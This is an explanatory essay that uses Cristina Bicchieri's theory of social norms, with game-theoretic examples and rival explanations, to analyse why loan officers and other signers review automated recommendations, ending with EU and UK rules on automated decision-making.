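# Empirical and normative expectations behind human sign-off on automated decisions

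## Human sign-off and the two kinds of expectation

Human sign-off is a requirement that a named person approve an automated recommendation before it takes effect. Lenders, employers, hospitals and benefit offices use it for decisions that software could make alone. Suppose a bank's program scores every loan application and recommends refusing one. The bank doesn't send the refusal letter until a loan officer, the signer, approves the refusal and is recorded by name as having done so. If the software determines what happens to the applicant, the refusal is an automated decision, even if someone approves it afterwards.

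Law, the fear of lawsuits and the officer's own conscience could all keep her in that position. Less obviously, she may read the files because she believes that other officers read theirs and would think badly of her if she didn't. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave a theory of practices that depend on such beliefs about what others do and disapprove of. The theory is precise enough to distinguish these practices from ones that look identical but depend on something else.

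### Approval, review and appeal

A signature shows that someone approved the recommendation, but not that anyone opened the file, noticed a payslip the software had misread, or seriously considered granting the loan. This further work is substantive review. An officer who spends twenty minutes on each file and one who spends four seconds can leave the same record.

The UK provisions for law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018, amended in 2025), define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For recruiters, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says that meeting this test requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. An officer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button would not meet that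 requirement. Many signers may be close to that position, since the *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

In an appeal, a person looks at the case only after the refusal has taken effect and the applicant has complained. Appeals reach the people who know they can complain and have the patience to do it, whereas sign-off covers every applicant. A country can move from sign-off towards appeal. For example, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator's view that the 2025 reform replaced a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards."

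These distinctions help identify what each person is choosing. If the bank's system requires a click to release a refusal, the officer has no real choice about signing, but she does choose whether to review the refusal. Her managers choose whether to keep the sign-off requirement. Beliefs about other people could influence either choice.

### What the officer believes about other people

An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people actually do. The officer has one if she believes that most of her colleagues open the file before they approve a refusal. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one should do, for instance that most of her colleagues think an officer ought to open the file. Because it is a belief about other people's beliefs, she can easily get it wrong. A personal normative belief is her own view of the matter, rather than a belief about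 her colleagues. She might think that an applicant deserves a human look, or that the review is a waste of her time.

The word "should" can express either prudence or obligation. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri (2016) imagines two women who both say that a wife should not commit adultery, one because she thinks adulterers always get caught and the other because she thinks adultery is a betrayal. If detection became unlikely, only the first woman would change her mind. Similarly, an officer's colleagues might think she should read files only because auditors sample them and she could get into trouble. Their view would be prudent advice rather than a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, which concerns an obligation that others feel entitled to reproach her for neglecting.

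People's own views can differ widely from the views they attribute to others. Bicchieri cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, who all said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Personal views are also a poor guide to conduct. In a UNICEF study of violence against children, which she also cites, a median of 50 percent of caregivers who disapproved of physical punishment used it anyway, measured across countries. So if a bank's officers say that review is a good thing, the bank learns rather little about what they will do.

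The relevant beliefs are about the officer's reference network, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to her choice. These might be the six other officers on her floor and the supervisor who trained her. The network can include people who are far away, and her beliefs about them can be out of date. Bicchieri's example is the gangsters in the television series *The Sopranos*, who model themselves on Italian customs that modern Italians gave up long ago. Similarly, a loan officer who learned the job in 2005 may have an outdated idea of how careful lenders behave.

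Finally, a person has a conditional preference for following a rule if she prefers to follow it only when she has certain expectations about others. "Preference" here means what someone would choose, all things considered, so a person with a chocolate allergy can prefer vanilla while liking chocolate more. Likewise, the officer can find review dreary and still prefer to do it. Her preference is conditional if she would choose otherwise after learning that her colleagues had stopped reviewing or no longer cared about it.

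### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

The 2006 book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the formal definition. It applies only to rules for mixed-motive games, situations in which people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large share of its members meet the following conditions, stated here in terms of the loan officer:

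1. *Knowledge of the rule.* She knows that a rule exists, "read the file before approving a refusal", and that it applies to cases like this one.
2. *Conditional preference.* She prefers to follow the rule on condition that both of these hold:
   - *Empirical expectations:* she believes that sufficiently many others follow it.
   - *Normative expectations:* she believes that sufficiently many others expect her to follow it. In a variant for people who need more of a push, she also believes that those others prefer her to follow it and may sanction her, by punishment or reward.

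A norm can exist without anybody following it, because the definition covers people who *would* follow the rule if their expectations were met. Bicchieri calls these people conditional followers and distinguishes them from actual followers. A bank could therefore have a norm of review in an office where nobody reviews. The threshold for "sufficiently many" also varies from person to person. One officer may stop reading when she thinks a third of her colleagues have stopped, while another continues until she believes almost all of them have.

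The knowledge condition lets people evade a norm by avoiding the situations it covers. Bicchieri recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They didn't break the norm of reciprocity, because they kept it from applying. A lender that relabelled refusals as "incomplete applications" would evade a norm that covers only refusals in much the same way.

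The sanctions variant raises a harder problem for sign-off, because colleagues can see a signature but usually cannot see whether the officer reviewed the file. On Bicchieri's account, people meet others' expectations because they are afraid, want to please, or accept the expectations as reasonable. The first two motives depend on others being able to see what the person does. Unless the system logs how long each file stays open, an officer working alone is motivated to review files only by her sense that her colleagues are right to expect it.

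Poor visibility distorts empirical expectations too. Bicchieri notes that when conduct is private, people often infer that others comply from the consequences they can see, and are mistaken when those consequences have another cause. If the software improves, complaints about bad refusals will fall whether or not anyone reads the files. Officers could then go on believing for years that their colleagues read the files diligently, even though they had stopped.

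In the later chapter, Bicchieri restates the definition more simply. People prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe most of their reference network follows it and believes they ought to follow it. The wording no longer includes the mixed-motive requirement, and she allows for norms, such as child marriage, that do not seem to protect the wider community from any harm. It is not obvious that human sign-off solves a cooperation problem, but under the later definition it could be a social norm even if it benefited nobody.

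### Practices that look the same from outside

Suppose every officer in the bank reads every file. To tell what sort of practice this is, we also need to know what each officer's preference for reading the files depends on, and so what she would do if her beliefs about the other officers changed.

| Practice | Why the officer reads the file | If she believed others had stopped | If she believed others no longer minded |
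|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | It meets a need of her own | Continues | Continues |
| Moral rule | She is convinced that she owes it to the applicant | Continues | Continues |
| Descriptive norm | She expects others to do it, and wants to do as they do | Stops | Continues |
| Convention | She expects others to do it, and everyone does better by matching | Stops, or switches with the rest | Continues |
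| Social norm | She expects others to do it and to think she ought to | Stops | Stops |

Bicchieri's standard example of a custom is using an umbrella. Everyone puts one up in the rain and knows that everyone else does too, but nobody does it because others do. If officers open the file because the software's summary screen is illegible, that is also a custom.

Descriptive norms cover imitation. Bicchieri mentions portfolio managers, who tend to make similar choices because nobody can predict the market and a bad result looks less bad when everyone shares it. Officers could review for the same reason, since if a refusal ends up in the newspapers, it is more comfortable to have done what their colleagues do. Many psychologists use "descriptive norm" more broadly, for any perception of what is common, which would include the umbrellas.

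In the 2006 chapter, a convention is a descriptive norm that people actually follow in a situation where they all want to do the same thing. When Sweden moved its traffic to the right-hand side of the road on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly because drivers wanted to be on the same side as everyone else. Parts of sign-off work like this. Officers may all initial the same box because the credit committee looks there, and they would happily use a different box if the committee looked there instead. But it is hard to see reading the files as a convention, because reading takes time and an officer can gain by skimming even when all their colleagues read.

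Whether a rule is a social norm or a moral one depends on people's attitudes towards it. Bicchieri holds that fairness is a social norm for some people and a moral commitment for others, and she suggests listening to how they excuse a breach. Someone who says "others are unfair too" shows that their commitment always depended on what others did. A loan officer who skips files might similarly say "nobody reads them any more". An officer with a moral conviction might also skip a file on a bad day, but she would not use her colleagues' behaviour to justify it.

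All of these people can work in the same office, and a practice can become a social norm over time. Bicchieri describes groups whose members at first avoid smoking without disapproving of it. A social norm forms later, when they begin to disapprove. Review might have changed similarly. Before there was software, it was the only way to reach a decision, and it might since have become something officers owe one another.

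### Two lenders who could both stop

Bicchieri's most ambitious claim is that a social norm changes the game people are playing. An invented case illustrates this. Two lenders, Ashby and Brook, serve the same town, and each must decide whether its officers will review recommended refusals or let them through unread. If neither reviews, each earns 1 (in hundreds of thousands of pounds a year). Each lender that reviews makes local people more willing to apply for loans, which adds 3 to each lender's earnings. The lender that reviews pays the full cost of 4 itself.

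If both review, each earns 1 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 3. If neither does, each earns 1. If only Brook reviews, Brook earns 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, while Ashby gets the extra trade without reviewing and earns 1 + 3 = 4. Ashby's figure comes first in each cell.

| | Brook reviews | Brook drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Ashby reviews** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ashby drops review** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs in Bicchieri's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard mixed-motive game. Ashby and Brook each earn 1 more by dropping review, whatever the other does. So both drop it and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both keeping it.

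Now let both lenders be sensitive to a norm: review, provided that the other lender reviews. Bicchieri writes a norm follower's utility as

*utility = own payoff − k × (largest loss that a breach causes to anyone other than the violator)*

where *k* is zero or more and measures how much the person cares about the norm. Set *k* at 1 for both. If Ashby drops review while Brook keeps it, Brook gets 0 when it should have had 3, so Ashby's 4 shrinks to 4 − 3 = 1. If Ashby is the one left reviewing alone, its 0 falls to −3, because Bicchieri's norm follower dislikes being the victim of a breach as well as committing one. When both drop review, the norm no longer applies and nothing changes.

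| | Brook reviews | Brook drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Ashby reviews** | 3, 3 | −3, 1 |
| **Ashby drops review** | 1, −3 | 1, 1 |

Ashby now does best to review if Brook reviews (3 against 1) and to drop review if Brook does (1 against −3). This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other and there are two stable outcomes, one better for both. With these payoffs, any *k* above one third makes reviewing the best reply to a lender that reviews.

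Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects. If Ashby thinks Brook will review with probability *p*, reviewing is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, and dropping it is worth 1 regardless. Reviewing is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. (Bicchieri's appendix puts the cutoff at one half in a similar example, though the payoffs printed there give five sevenths.) So even a lender that cares about the norm and would much prefer that both review will stop if it thinks the other is as likely to drop review as to keep it. Bicchieri points to repeated experiments in which cooperation starts high and collapses once some players defect, as one would expect if people began with hopeful beliefs and revised them.

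Philosophers before Bicchieri treated norms as equilibria, stable patterns in which each person's conduct is the best reply to everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes their shared idea of a norm as a cluster of self-fulfilling expectations. This fits the lenders well, since they get whichever outcome they both expect, review or neglect.

Bicchieri argues that motives lead to different conduct once conditions change, so the lenders' motives would matter even if both now review. To test for motive, she proposes telling one player that the other will have to do the opposite of whatever the first player does, so that the first must either cheat or be cheated. If the loss is modest, a benevolent person will choose to be cheated, whereas someone who merely follows the norm sees no reason to.

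The game also may not fit sign-off. One reason is that its result depends on the cost of review. Suppose review catches so many software errors that its net cost falls from 4 to 2. Reviewing then yields 5 rather than 4 if the other lender reviews, and 2 rather than 1 if it doesn't. Each lender would review out of self-interest, and no norm would be needed. Another reason is that the table leaves out the refused applicant, who has most to lose from an unread file. The utility function counts only losses to players, so the applicant's loss has no effect unless the modeller adds the applicant as a player with no moves. Finally, the officer who signs off is not the lender. Officers in one bank could face a similar game if skipping the files saves each of them an hour a day, but gives management a reason to abolish their jobs when they all do it. That game would have different payoffs, so the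 numbers here may not carry over.

### A simplified choice rule

Nobody is likely to measure those payoffs for a working loan officer. A rougher rule keeps the structure of the theory and drops most of the arithmetic. The signer keeps reviewing if

*E > e*, *N > n* and *w > c*.

*E* is the share of people in her reference network who she believes review, and *e* is the minimum value of *E* needed for her to review too. *N* is the share who she believes think she ought to review, and *n* is her threshold for *N*. The weight she places on the norm is *w*, and *c* is the time and trouble reviewing takes her.

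This rule simplifies Bicchieri's norm-based utility, and she does not state it in this form. The closest version in her own work is a later model described in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020). In that model, unless a player believes that every other player will follow some rule, only her material payoff counts towards her utility, and the norm has no effect on it. The simplified rule relaxes this condition to a threshold and adds a second threshold for normative expectations, which the model includes less directly, through the player's guesses about which actions count as appropriate. It also replaces the losses to other players with a single fixed weight.

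Suppose the officer has ten colleagues in mind. She believes that eight of them (*E*) read their files, and she will review hers only if she believes that at least six (*e*) do. She also believes that seven think she ought to read hers, and she needs at least five to think so. She puts the weight of the norm at 3 and the effort of review (*c*) at 2, so she reviews. Then a colleague tells her that only four of the ten still read their files. Her opinion of review and her estimate of what the others would say about it have not changed, but *E* has fallen below *e*, so she stops. She would also have stopped if her expectations had stayed the same but her workload had doubled, raising *c* to 4, and the two cases would look alike to an observer.

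The rule is crude in that it does not let strong disapproval make up for weak example. This may matter, since real people surely trade the two off to some extent. The rule also covers only officers whose reviewing depends on the norm. An officer who reads files out of conviction will keep reading them even when *E* is zero, and an observer who expected her to stop will learn that her reviewing does not depend on the norm.

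Bicchieri calls her account a rational reconstruction and insists that people mostly follow norms without thinking, so the officer doesn't need to calculate anything. Her example is a man who tells the truth as a matter of course. If asked whether he would still do so in a world where everybody lied, he may discover that he wouldn't. In that case, his preference was always conditional, but nothing had happened to reveal it.

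An officer who has read every file for fifteen years may be in the same position. Finding that she reviews files and expects her colleagues to do so would not show that she reviews because of that expectation. People in Philadelphia expect each other to wear coats in January, but they wear them for warmth. Bicchieri recalls computer students at Carnegie Mellon who crossed the winter snow in shorts and flip-flops. Seeing them persuaded nobody else to leave a coat at home. Testing whether an expectation matters requires changing that belief while holding everything else constant. There is some evidence that changing such beliefs can shift attitudes to AI: *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people's aversion to choosing AI over a human expert weakened when AI use was presented as the prevailing norm. The officer might stop reading files if she believed that the others had stopped,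 or if she believed that they still read theirs but no longer minded whether she did. These two possibilities need separate tests because the answers may differ.

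## Other reasons a human signature may persist

A loan officer may review every refusal for reasons unrelated to what her colleagues do or think, such as obeying the law, protecting herself from blame, or habit. We need to know what would make her stop before we can conclude that she reviews them because of a social norm.

### Law and liability

The simplest rival explanation is that officers review refusals because the law requires it and the bank tells them to. An officer who reviews for this reason would stop soon after the bank's lawyers said the law no longer required it. Until then she would carry on, even if a study showed that her reviews caught no errors and every colleague thought the rule was silly. Legal duty explains why officers sign better than it explains why they read, though, because an auditor can easily prove that a signature is missing but not that an officer signed without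 reading.

Liability may also keep an officer reading and signing. If a rejected applicant sues, someone will ask who approved the refusal, and the officer would like to be able to show that she looked at the file. The bank may also want her name on it so that it has somebody to blame. An officer who reads files only because of liability would stop if nobody could hold her responsible for a mistake. Her colleagues' opinions wouldn't matter to her, but their conduct might. If a court would compare her with an ordinary careful officer, learning that other officers have stopped reading makes it safer for her to stop too. From outside, this looks just like a descriptive norm. To tell the two apart, we would have to remove the liability and see whether news about her colleagues still affected her.

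Fear of blame can also discourage real review. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong. A loan officer can blame the software if she confirms a bad refusal, but not if she overrules it and approves a loan that defaults. So if liability is why sign-off persists, we should expect people to sign off on many decisions and overrule few.

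### Accuracy and the dislike of machine judgement

The officer may instead review decisions because she thinks her review prevents errors. She can phone the applicant, or she may know that the factory listed as his employer closed last week. Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can improve the results if she makes different mistakes and knows when to intervene.

However, the officer can catch errors and still make the decisions less accurate overall. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong. She overturns 20 of those, but she also overturns 30 refusals that were right, so there are now 60 wrong decisions instead of 50. If she cares only about accuracy and thinks both kinds of mistake equally bad, she should stop reviewing when she sees these figures. Her colleagues' moral views about review would not change her mind, but their behavior might, since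 she could take their stopping as a sign that the software had improved.

Even if review prevents errors, that may not be why it persists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the goal a norm serves is usually not the reason it emerged, and that many norms persist despite being inefficient and widely unpopular.

People can also prefer human judgement even when it is no more accurate. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and Sunstein and Gaffe collect the reasons for it. People like to keep control, as when they find their own way instead of using a navigation app. Some feel moral or emotional distaste for letting a machine decide on bail or medical treatment. Some believe that experts know things no algorithm could, or don't understand why algorithms perform well. Some may forgive a person's error more readily than an algorithm's. Others are uneasy with new technology in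 general, or think it unsuited to a particular task, such as naming a child.

These reasons have little in common. The belief that experts have special knowledge is a belief about accuracy, and evidence could correct it. Sunstein and Gaffe also include status quo bias and conformity, and cite ride-sharing drivers' choices of location as an example of both. So finding that loan officers are averse to the algorithm doesn't rule out a norm, because conformity may cause their aversion.

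The remaining separate explanation is that the officer objects to a machine judging people, however well it does so. We could test this by telling her that a trainee had written the same recommendation. If she objects only to the machine, she will now approve the refusal without reading the file. Neither error rates nor her colleagues' indifference would change her mind about the machine.

### Conviction, self-interest and habit

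An officer with a moral conviction would also object to the trainee if the trainee had refused people without considering their cases. She thinks applicants have a claim to somebody's attention. In her view, even a correct decision made without it wrongs the applicant, just as a judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin wrongs him. She would keep reading the files if the law were repealed or every other officer had stopped, but not if she came to think applicants had no such claim, perhaps because they told her they would rather have an instant answer.

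Officers also have an interest in keeping their jobs, which the bank might cut if refusals could go out without their sign-off. An officer with this motive would stop defending sign-off if the bank offered her an equally good post elsewhere. Self-interest explains why officers as a group might lobby to keep the requirement, but it explains less well why an individual officer reads the files. Her careful reading does little to save everyone's job, and unless managers check, she can skim the files and the requirement will still protect her.

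Finally, she may open the file out of habit, because it is the next thing on the screen. If so, news about the law, the error rate or her colleagues might have no effect, but a redesign that hid the file behind a menu could quickly end a fifteen-year practice. Similarly, an organisation may keep a sign-off step because nobody has had a reason to remove it. A ten-minute experiment could mistake norm-following for habit, because people who follow a norm without thinking about it may take weeks to react to news.

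### What would make the officer stop

Each officer in the table has only one reason to review. The last two columns show what she would do if she learned something new about her colleagues and nothing else changed.

| Why she reviews | What would make her stop | If others have stopped | If others no longer mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Repeal of the duty | Continues | Continues |
| Fear of liability | Protection from blame | May stop, if courts judge her by common practice | Continues |
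| Belief that review reduces errors | Evidence that her reviews do not help | May stop, if she infers that the software has improved | Continues |
| Moral conviction | Deciding that applicants have no claim to a person's attention | Continues | Continues |
| Dislike of machine judgement | A human source for the recommendation | Continues | Continues |
| Interest in keeping her role | An equally good job elsewhere | Continues | Continues |
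| Habit | A change in her routine | Continues | Continues |
| Descriptive norm | Believing that others have stopped | Stops | Continues |
| Social norm | Believing that others have stopped, or that they no longer mind | Stops | Stops |

Telling an officer what her colleagues think about sign-off is a better test for a social norm than telling her what they do, because news of their conduct could also affect an officer who worries about lawsuits or errors. But it is hard to change one belief alone. If she hears that nobody minds a missing signature any more, she may guess that the law has changed.

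### How law changes what people think others approve of

The explanations are hard to separate because a law may change what people think others approve of, as well as threatening them with penalties. The officer could then be following a norm that a statute helped to create. This effect is difficult to demonstrate because legislators often follow public opinion. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) addresses the problem by studying legal limits. Selling alcohol to someone aged 17 years and 11 months is hardly more harmful than selling it to someone aged 18 years and one month, so without a law, people should judge the two sales almost alike. If they judge them very differently, the law is probably the cause.

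In the main experiment, 1,248 participants in the UK read vignettes, which are short cases whose details vary at random. The cases were about a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a local vandal, an adult who has sex with a younger person he met at a party, a traveller with undeclared cash, a driver who has been drinking, and a driver on a motorway. Each participant saw one version of each case, with the conduct just inside or just outside the legal limit, and rated the conduct on a four-point scale from very appropriate (+1) to very inappropriate (−1). Most could win £30 by matching the most common answer in a group of participants, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed. A separate group gave their own opinions.

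Ratings for alcohol, sex and cash fell by an estimated 0.8 to 1.1 points at the legal limit, on a scale where neighbouring answers are 0.67 points apart. Ratings for the two driving offences fell by about half as much in the general population, and students' ratings for speeding did not clearly fall.

Participants might simply have used the legal limit as a convenient way to agree with one another. To check, Lane and colleagues gave another 1,554 people cases with an additional, unofficial limit, such as a petition to allow 75 miles per hour. Ratings did not change abruptly at the unofficial limit in seven of ten tests, and they fell as much as at the legal limit in only one, for drink driving. They also found effects among 248 students in China, although the strongest there were for cash and speeding.

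They explain the results by what breaking the law reveals about a person. Suppose a shopkeeper gains 10 from a sale that does 2 units of harm, and each unit bothers him by an amount *θ*, which measures how much he cares about other people. Leaving his reputation aside, he will make the sale if 2*θ* is less than 10, so if *θ* is below 5. Now suppose the customer is just under age and the expected penalty is 4. The sale is worth only 6 to him, so he will make it only if *θ* is below 3. Observers who see the illegal sale can infer that he cares less about other people than the legal sale would have suggested, although the harm is almost the same. In a further experiment, participants did expect people who broke the law to be less honest than people who stayed just within it. The inference is weaker when someone could have broken the law by accident, or when the police can't measure the offence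 accurately, which may be why the effects were smaller for driving.

Participants in these experiments did not judge automated decisions. If the results carry over, a legal duty of human review would lead officers to think that others disapprove of skipping it. But the effect may be modest, because "meaningful involvement" has no sharp limit and a colleague can rarely tell when an officer's involvement falls short. A missing signature is much easier to detect. The law might therefore create a norm of signing but do little to strengthen a norm of reading. It could also strengthen moral conviction, since participants' own approval also dropped at the legal limits.

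If officers stop reviewing when a legal duty ends, they may have lost their fear of a penalty or their belief that colleagues care. Lane and colleagues cite Funk's 2007 study of Swiss cantons that abolished the legal duty to vote. Turnout fell, although the fine had been less than a dollar in most cases. Fear of such a small fine can hardly explain the fall, but Funk didn't measure norms, so we can't be sure that norms explain it. To tell the two explanations apart for sign-off, someone would have to measure officers' normative expectations before and after the repeal.

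### Conviction alongside other people's opinions

People can also act on their own convictions and other people's opinions at the same time. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured both in 250 participants in Cologne. Participants first rated online how appropriate each possible move in four money games was, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own. In the terms used here, the first rating measures a normative expectation and the second a personal normative belief. The two ratings differed in about half of cases.

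About four weeks later, the same people played the games in a laboratory for real money. In one game, a player divides €10 between herself and a stranger. The other games involve giving money that is subject to a tax, rejecting a mean offer, and paying to punish someone for meanness. Bašić and Verrina assumed that each person chooses the move with the highest

*utility = value of the money + γ × social rating + δ × own rating*

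where both ratings run from −1 to 1. When choices were private, the estimated weights across all four games were 0.44 for each euro, 0.51 for the social rating (*γ*) and 0.93 for the player's own rating (*δ*). In other words, a one-point rise in a player's own rating of a move affected her choice as much as an extra €2.10, while a one-point rise in the social rating was worth about €1.20.

Some participants learned before playing that they would later have to stand up, give their first names and read out their choices. In a joint estimate for both groups, the weight on the social rating was 0.37 for private choices and 1.12 for public ones. The weight on players' own ratings hardly differed, at 0.90 and 0.99. But the effect of publicity was clear in only two of the four games.

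An officer reading alone is more like the participants whose choices stayed private. If the comparison holds, her own opinion of review should influence her more than her colleagues' opinions do, and a public log of how long she kept each file open would increase their influence. But dividing €10 with a stranger is very different from lending. Bašić and Verrina also didn't change anyone's convictions, so they can't be certain that the convictions caused the choices, and they didn't measure what players expected others to do.

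Their formula shows how several reasons can combine. Suppose that the officer gives the effort of review a weight of 5, her conviction a weight of 3 and her colleagues' approval a weight of 4. She reviews, because 3 plus 4 is more than 5. If her colleagues stop caring, she stops reviewing, although her conviction is sincere and hasn't changed. She would also stop if she lost the conviction and kept the approval. Neither reason alone explains why she reviews. The table's row for moral conviction describes only an officer whose conviction outweighs the effort by itself.

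### Is a norm a preference or a shared judgement?

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood reject Bicchieri's requirement of a conditional preference. They hold that a rule is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of its members have the matching normative attitudes, and a significant proportion know that they do. Such attitudes include thinking people ought to follow the rule and disapproving of those who don't. A rule can therefore be a norm even if nobody follows it. They imagine a people called the Moldovans, most of whom think nobody should urinate in public swimming pools, but do it anyway and feel guilty. By the same reasoning, an office where everyone skims the files and feels bad about it has a norm of review.

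Bicchieri can accept that much. Henderson points out in *Book Review* (2014) that she explicitly allows for norms that people don't practise. She disagrees with the four philosophers about another of their invented peoples, the Philanthropians, who judge that everyone must give half their income to feed the poor and disapprove of anyone who gives less. Yet they have no desire to give, whatever others do, and they spend the money on luxuries. Brennan and his co-authors say that the Philanthropians have a norm of giving. On Bicchieri's definition they don't, because they lack the conditional preference it requires. Henderson doubts that the case makes sense, since people who really disapproved of meanness would surely care a little about what others did with their money.

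The disagreement could change a diagnosis of sign-off. Officers might all think that they ought to read the files, know that they all think so, and still be unwilling to read them under any circumstances. A survey of their opinions would find a norm as *Explaining Norms* defines it. A manager who relied on the survey might announce that officers at other branches read every file and expect everyone else to, but her officers still wouldn't read them. If she had used Bicchieri's definition, she would have asked whether the officers would read the files if others did.

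The best defence of Bicchieri comes from Gaus (2014), in a review also called *Explaining Norms*. He doubts that such counterexamples matter much to an explanatory theory. They test whether a definition matches how English speakers use the word "norm", whereas a social scientist wants a simple model that makes surprising predictions and survives experiments. Gaus thinks Bicchieri's model does this. His defence is persuasive here, because we want to know what keeps officers reading, whatever we call it. But it makes her account depend on the experiments, and the account would fail if officers' conduct did not respond to changes in their expectations, even if the definition sounded right.

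Brennan and his co-authors also distinguish moral norms from social norms differently. For them, a norm is moral if people's reasons for it don't rest, even partly, on a presumed social practice. An officer might think that applicants deserve a review whatever other banks or officers do, but be unable to face staying late to do it while her colleagues go home at five. Her reasons are moral, but her preference for reviewing is conditional on what her colleagues do. An interviewer who asked her why review matters would record a moral conviction, while an experimenter who told her that her colleagues had stopped would see her stop too. The experiment is the better guide to whether she will keep reviewing, though the interview may be the better guide to whether she would support a new rule requiring everyone to review.

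*Explaining Norms* also suggests that the core function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, which seems to fit sign-off well. Perhaps the rule that matters to officers is that someone must answer for a refusal, and reading the file is secondary. Henderson is unconvinced by the general claim, which he compares to saying that the function of automobiles is automotive transportation. Gaus adds that disapproval need not involve accountability, since he disapproves of eating sushi but doesn't hold sushi lovers to account. Even so, researchers should ask officers separately about answering for a refusal and about reading the file, because officers may feel strongly about only one.

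Other critics think that individual preferences cannot fully explain norms. Lahno (2016) argues in *Norms as Equilibria* that traditional rational-choice theory cannot fully explain why norms motivate people. Lawless objects in *Social Norms and Social Practices* to treating individuals' attitudes as more basic than the norms themselves. If they are right, Bicchieri has not fully explained why an officer feels bound by her colleagues' expectations. But both objections are consistent with the claim that the officer would stop reading if those expectations disappeared, so they would not change the diagnosis.

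### What the officer really thinks

Social scientists usually treat beliefs and preferences as private mental states, which they infer from people's behaviour or sincere answers. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, instead follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought of them as attributions we make to make sense of what people do and say. As children we learn to describe ourselves in the same way. On this view, an officer who has never had to discuss review may have no opinion about it until she answers a questionnaire. Similarly, Ross and Wang say that when a student binge drinks because she thinks everyone does, there may be no fact about whether she thinks people *ought* to.

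They use this idea to separate two situations that, they argue, Bicchieri conflates. In preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, people publicly support a rule they privately dislike because they fear the reaction if they speak up. In pluralistic ignorance, as psychologists first used the term, people are merely wrong about how others behave. Preference falsification can end suddenly once people discover how many others were pretending, while pluralistic ignorance tends to fade slowly as people learn the facts. So if a bank's officers all privately dislike human review, the bank could abandon it within weeks of one frank meeting.

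Ross and Wang would say that an officer who praises review in meetings and mocks it in the pub is expressing different preferences in different reference networks, though she may seem to be hiding her real opinion from her managers. A survey run by her employer might get a different answer from one run by her friends, and neither need be the one true answer. Bicchieri's theory can accommodate most of this, because a preference in her sense need not be a hidden mental state, and Ross and Wang themselves want to combine her model with Kuran's.

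Ross and Wang's doubts about moral conviction are more troublesome. They suspect that unconditional moral rules, as Bicchieri describes them, are too rare to matter much. They say that someone who announced a moral rule nobody else accepted would seem not to understand morality, and that the examples one can invent are silly, such as thinking it wrong to sign documents in green ink. But Gaus gives an example that isn't silly, a person who condemns slavery even though everyone else in her society accepts it. Ross and Wang could reply that she has a wider reference network in mind. They describe a Gambian mother who turns against the genital cutting of girls in the same way, as moving from a parochial network to a more universal one.

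The same could be true of a loan officer who keeps reading after learning that all her colleagues have stopped. She might be acting from conviction, as the table suggests, or perhaps the people who matter to her are the members of her professional institute, or her father, who managed a bank, and she would stop if she thought they had given up on review. If an experimenter changes the officer's beliefs about her colleagues and sees no effect, that rules out a social norm only among those colleagues.

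## What sign-off consists of in hiring, lending, medicine and government

If a loan officer cares more about her father's opinion than about that of the colleague at the next desk, a researcher who studies her colleagues will misunderstand her behaviour. A diagnosis therefore starts by stating the exact behaviour, the signer and the reference network. The question "Do banks have a norm of human oversight?" specifies none of these. A more useful question is "Do the underwriters in this team open the applicant's file before they approve a recommended refusal, and would they stop if they thought the rest of the team had stopped?"

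The behaviour should be something the signer can do or not do on an ordinary day. Approving a refusal, opening the file, phoning the applicant and overruling the software are separate behaviours. Refusals and approvals should also be distinguished, because some laws require a person's involvement in a refusal but allow software to approve a request alone. The description should include the law because a legal duty could explain a signature even if colleagues' opinions had no influence.

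### European rules that apply in every field

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are an online loan refusal and a rejected job application. An organisation may still decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, which this report treats as an appeal rather than sign-off.

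The Court of Justice of the European Union treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it, although the article's wording suggests a right that people have to claim. This gives organisations a legal reason for sign-off. If a person really takes part in the decision, it isn't solely automated and the prohibition doesn't apply.

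Britain has since loosened its version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with new articles, which apply the same test of meaningful human involvement as the law-enforcement rules. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation can now make most significant decisions by software alone if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

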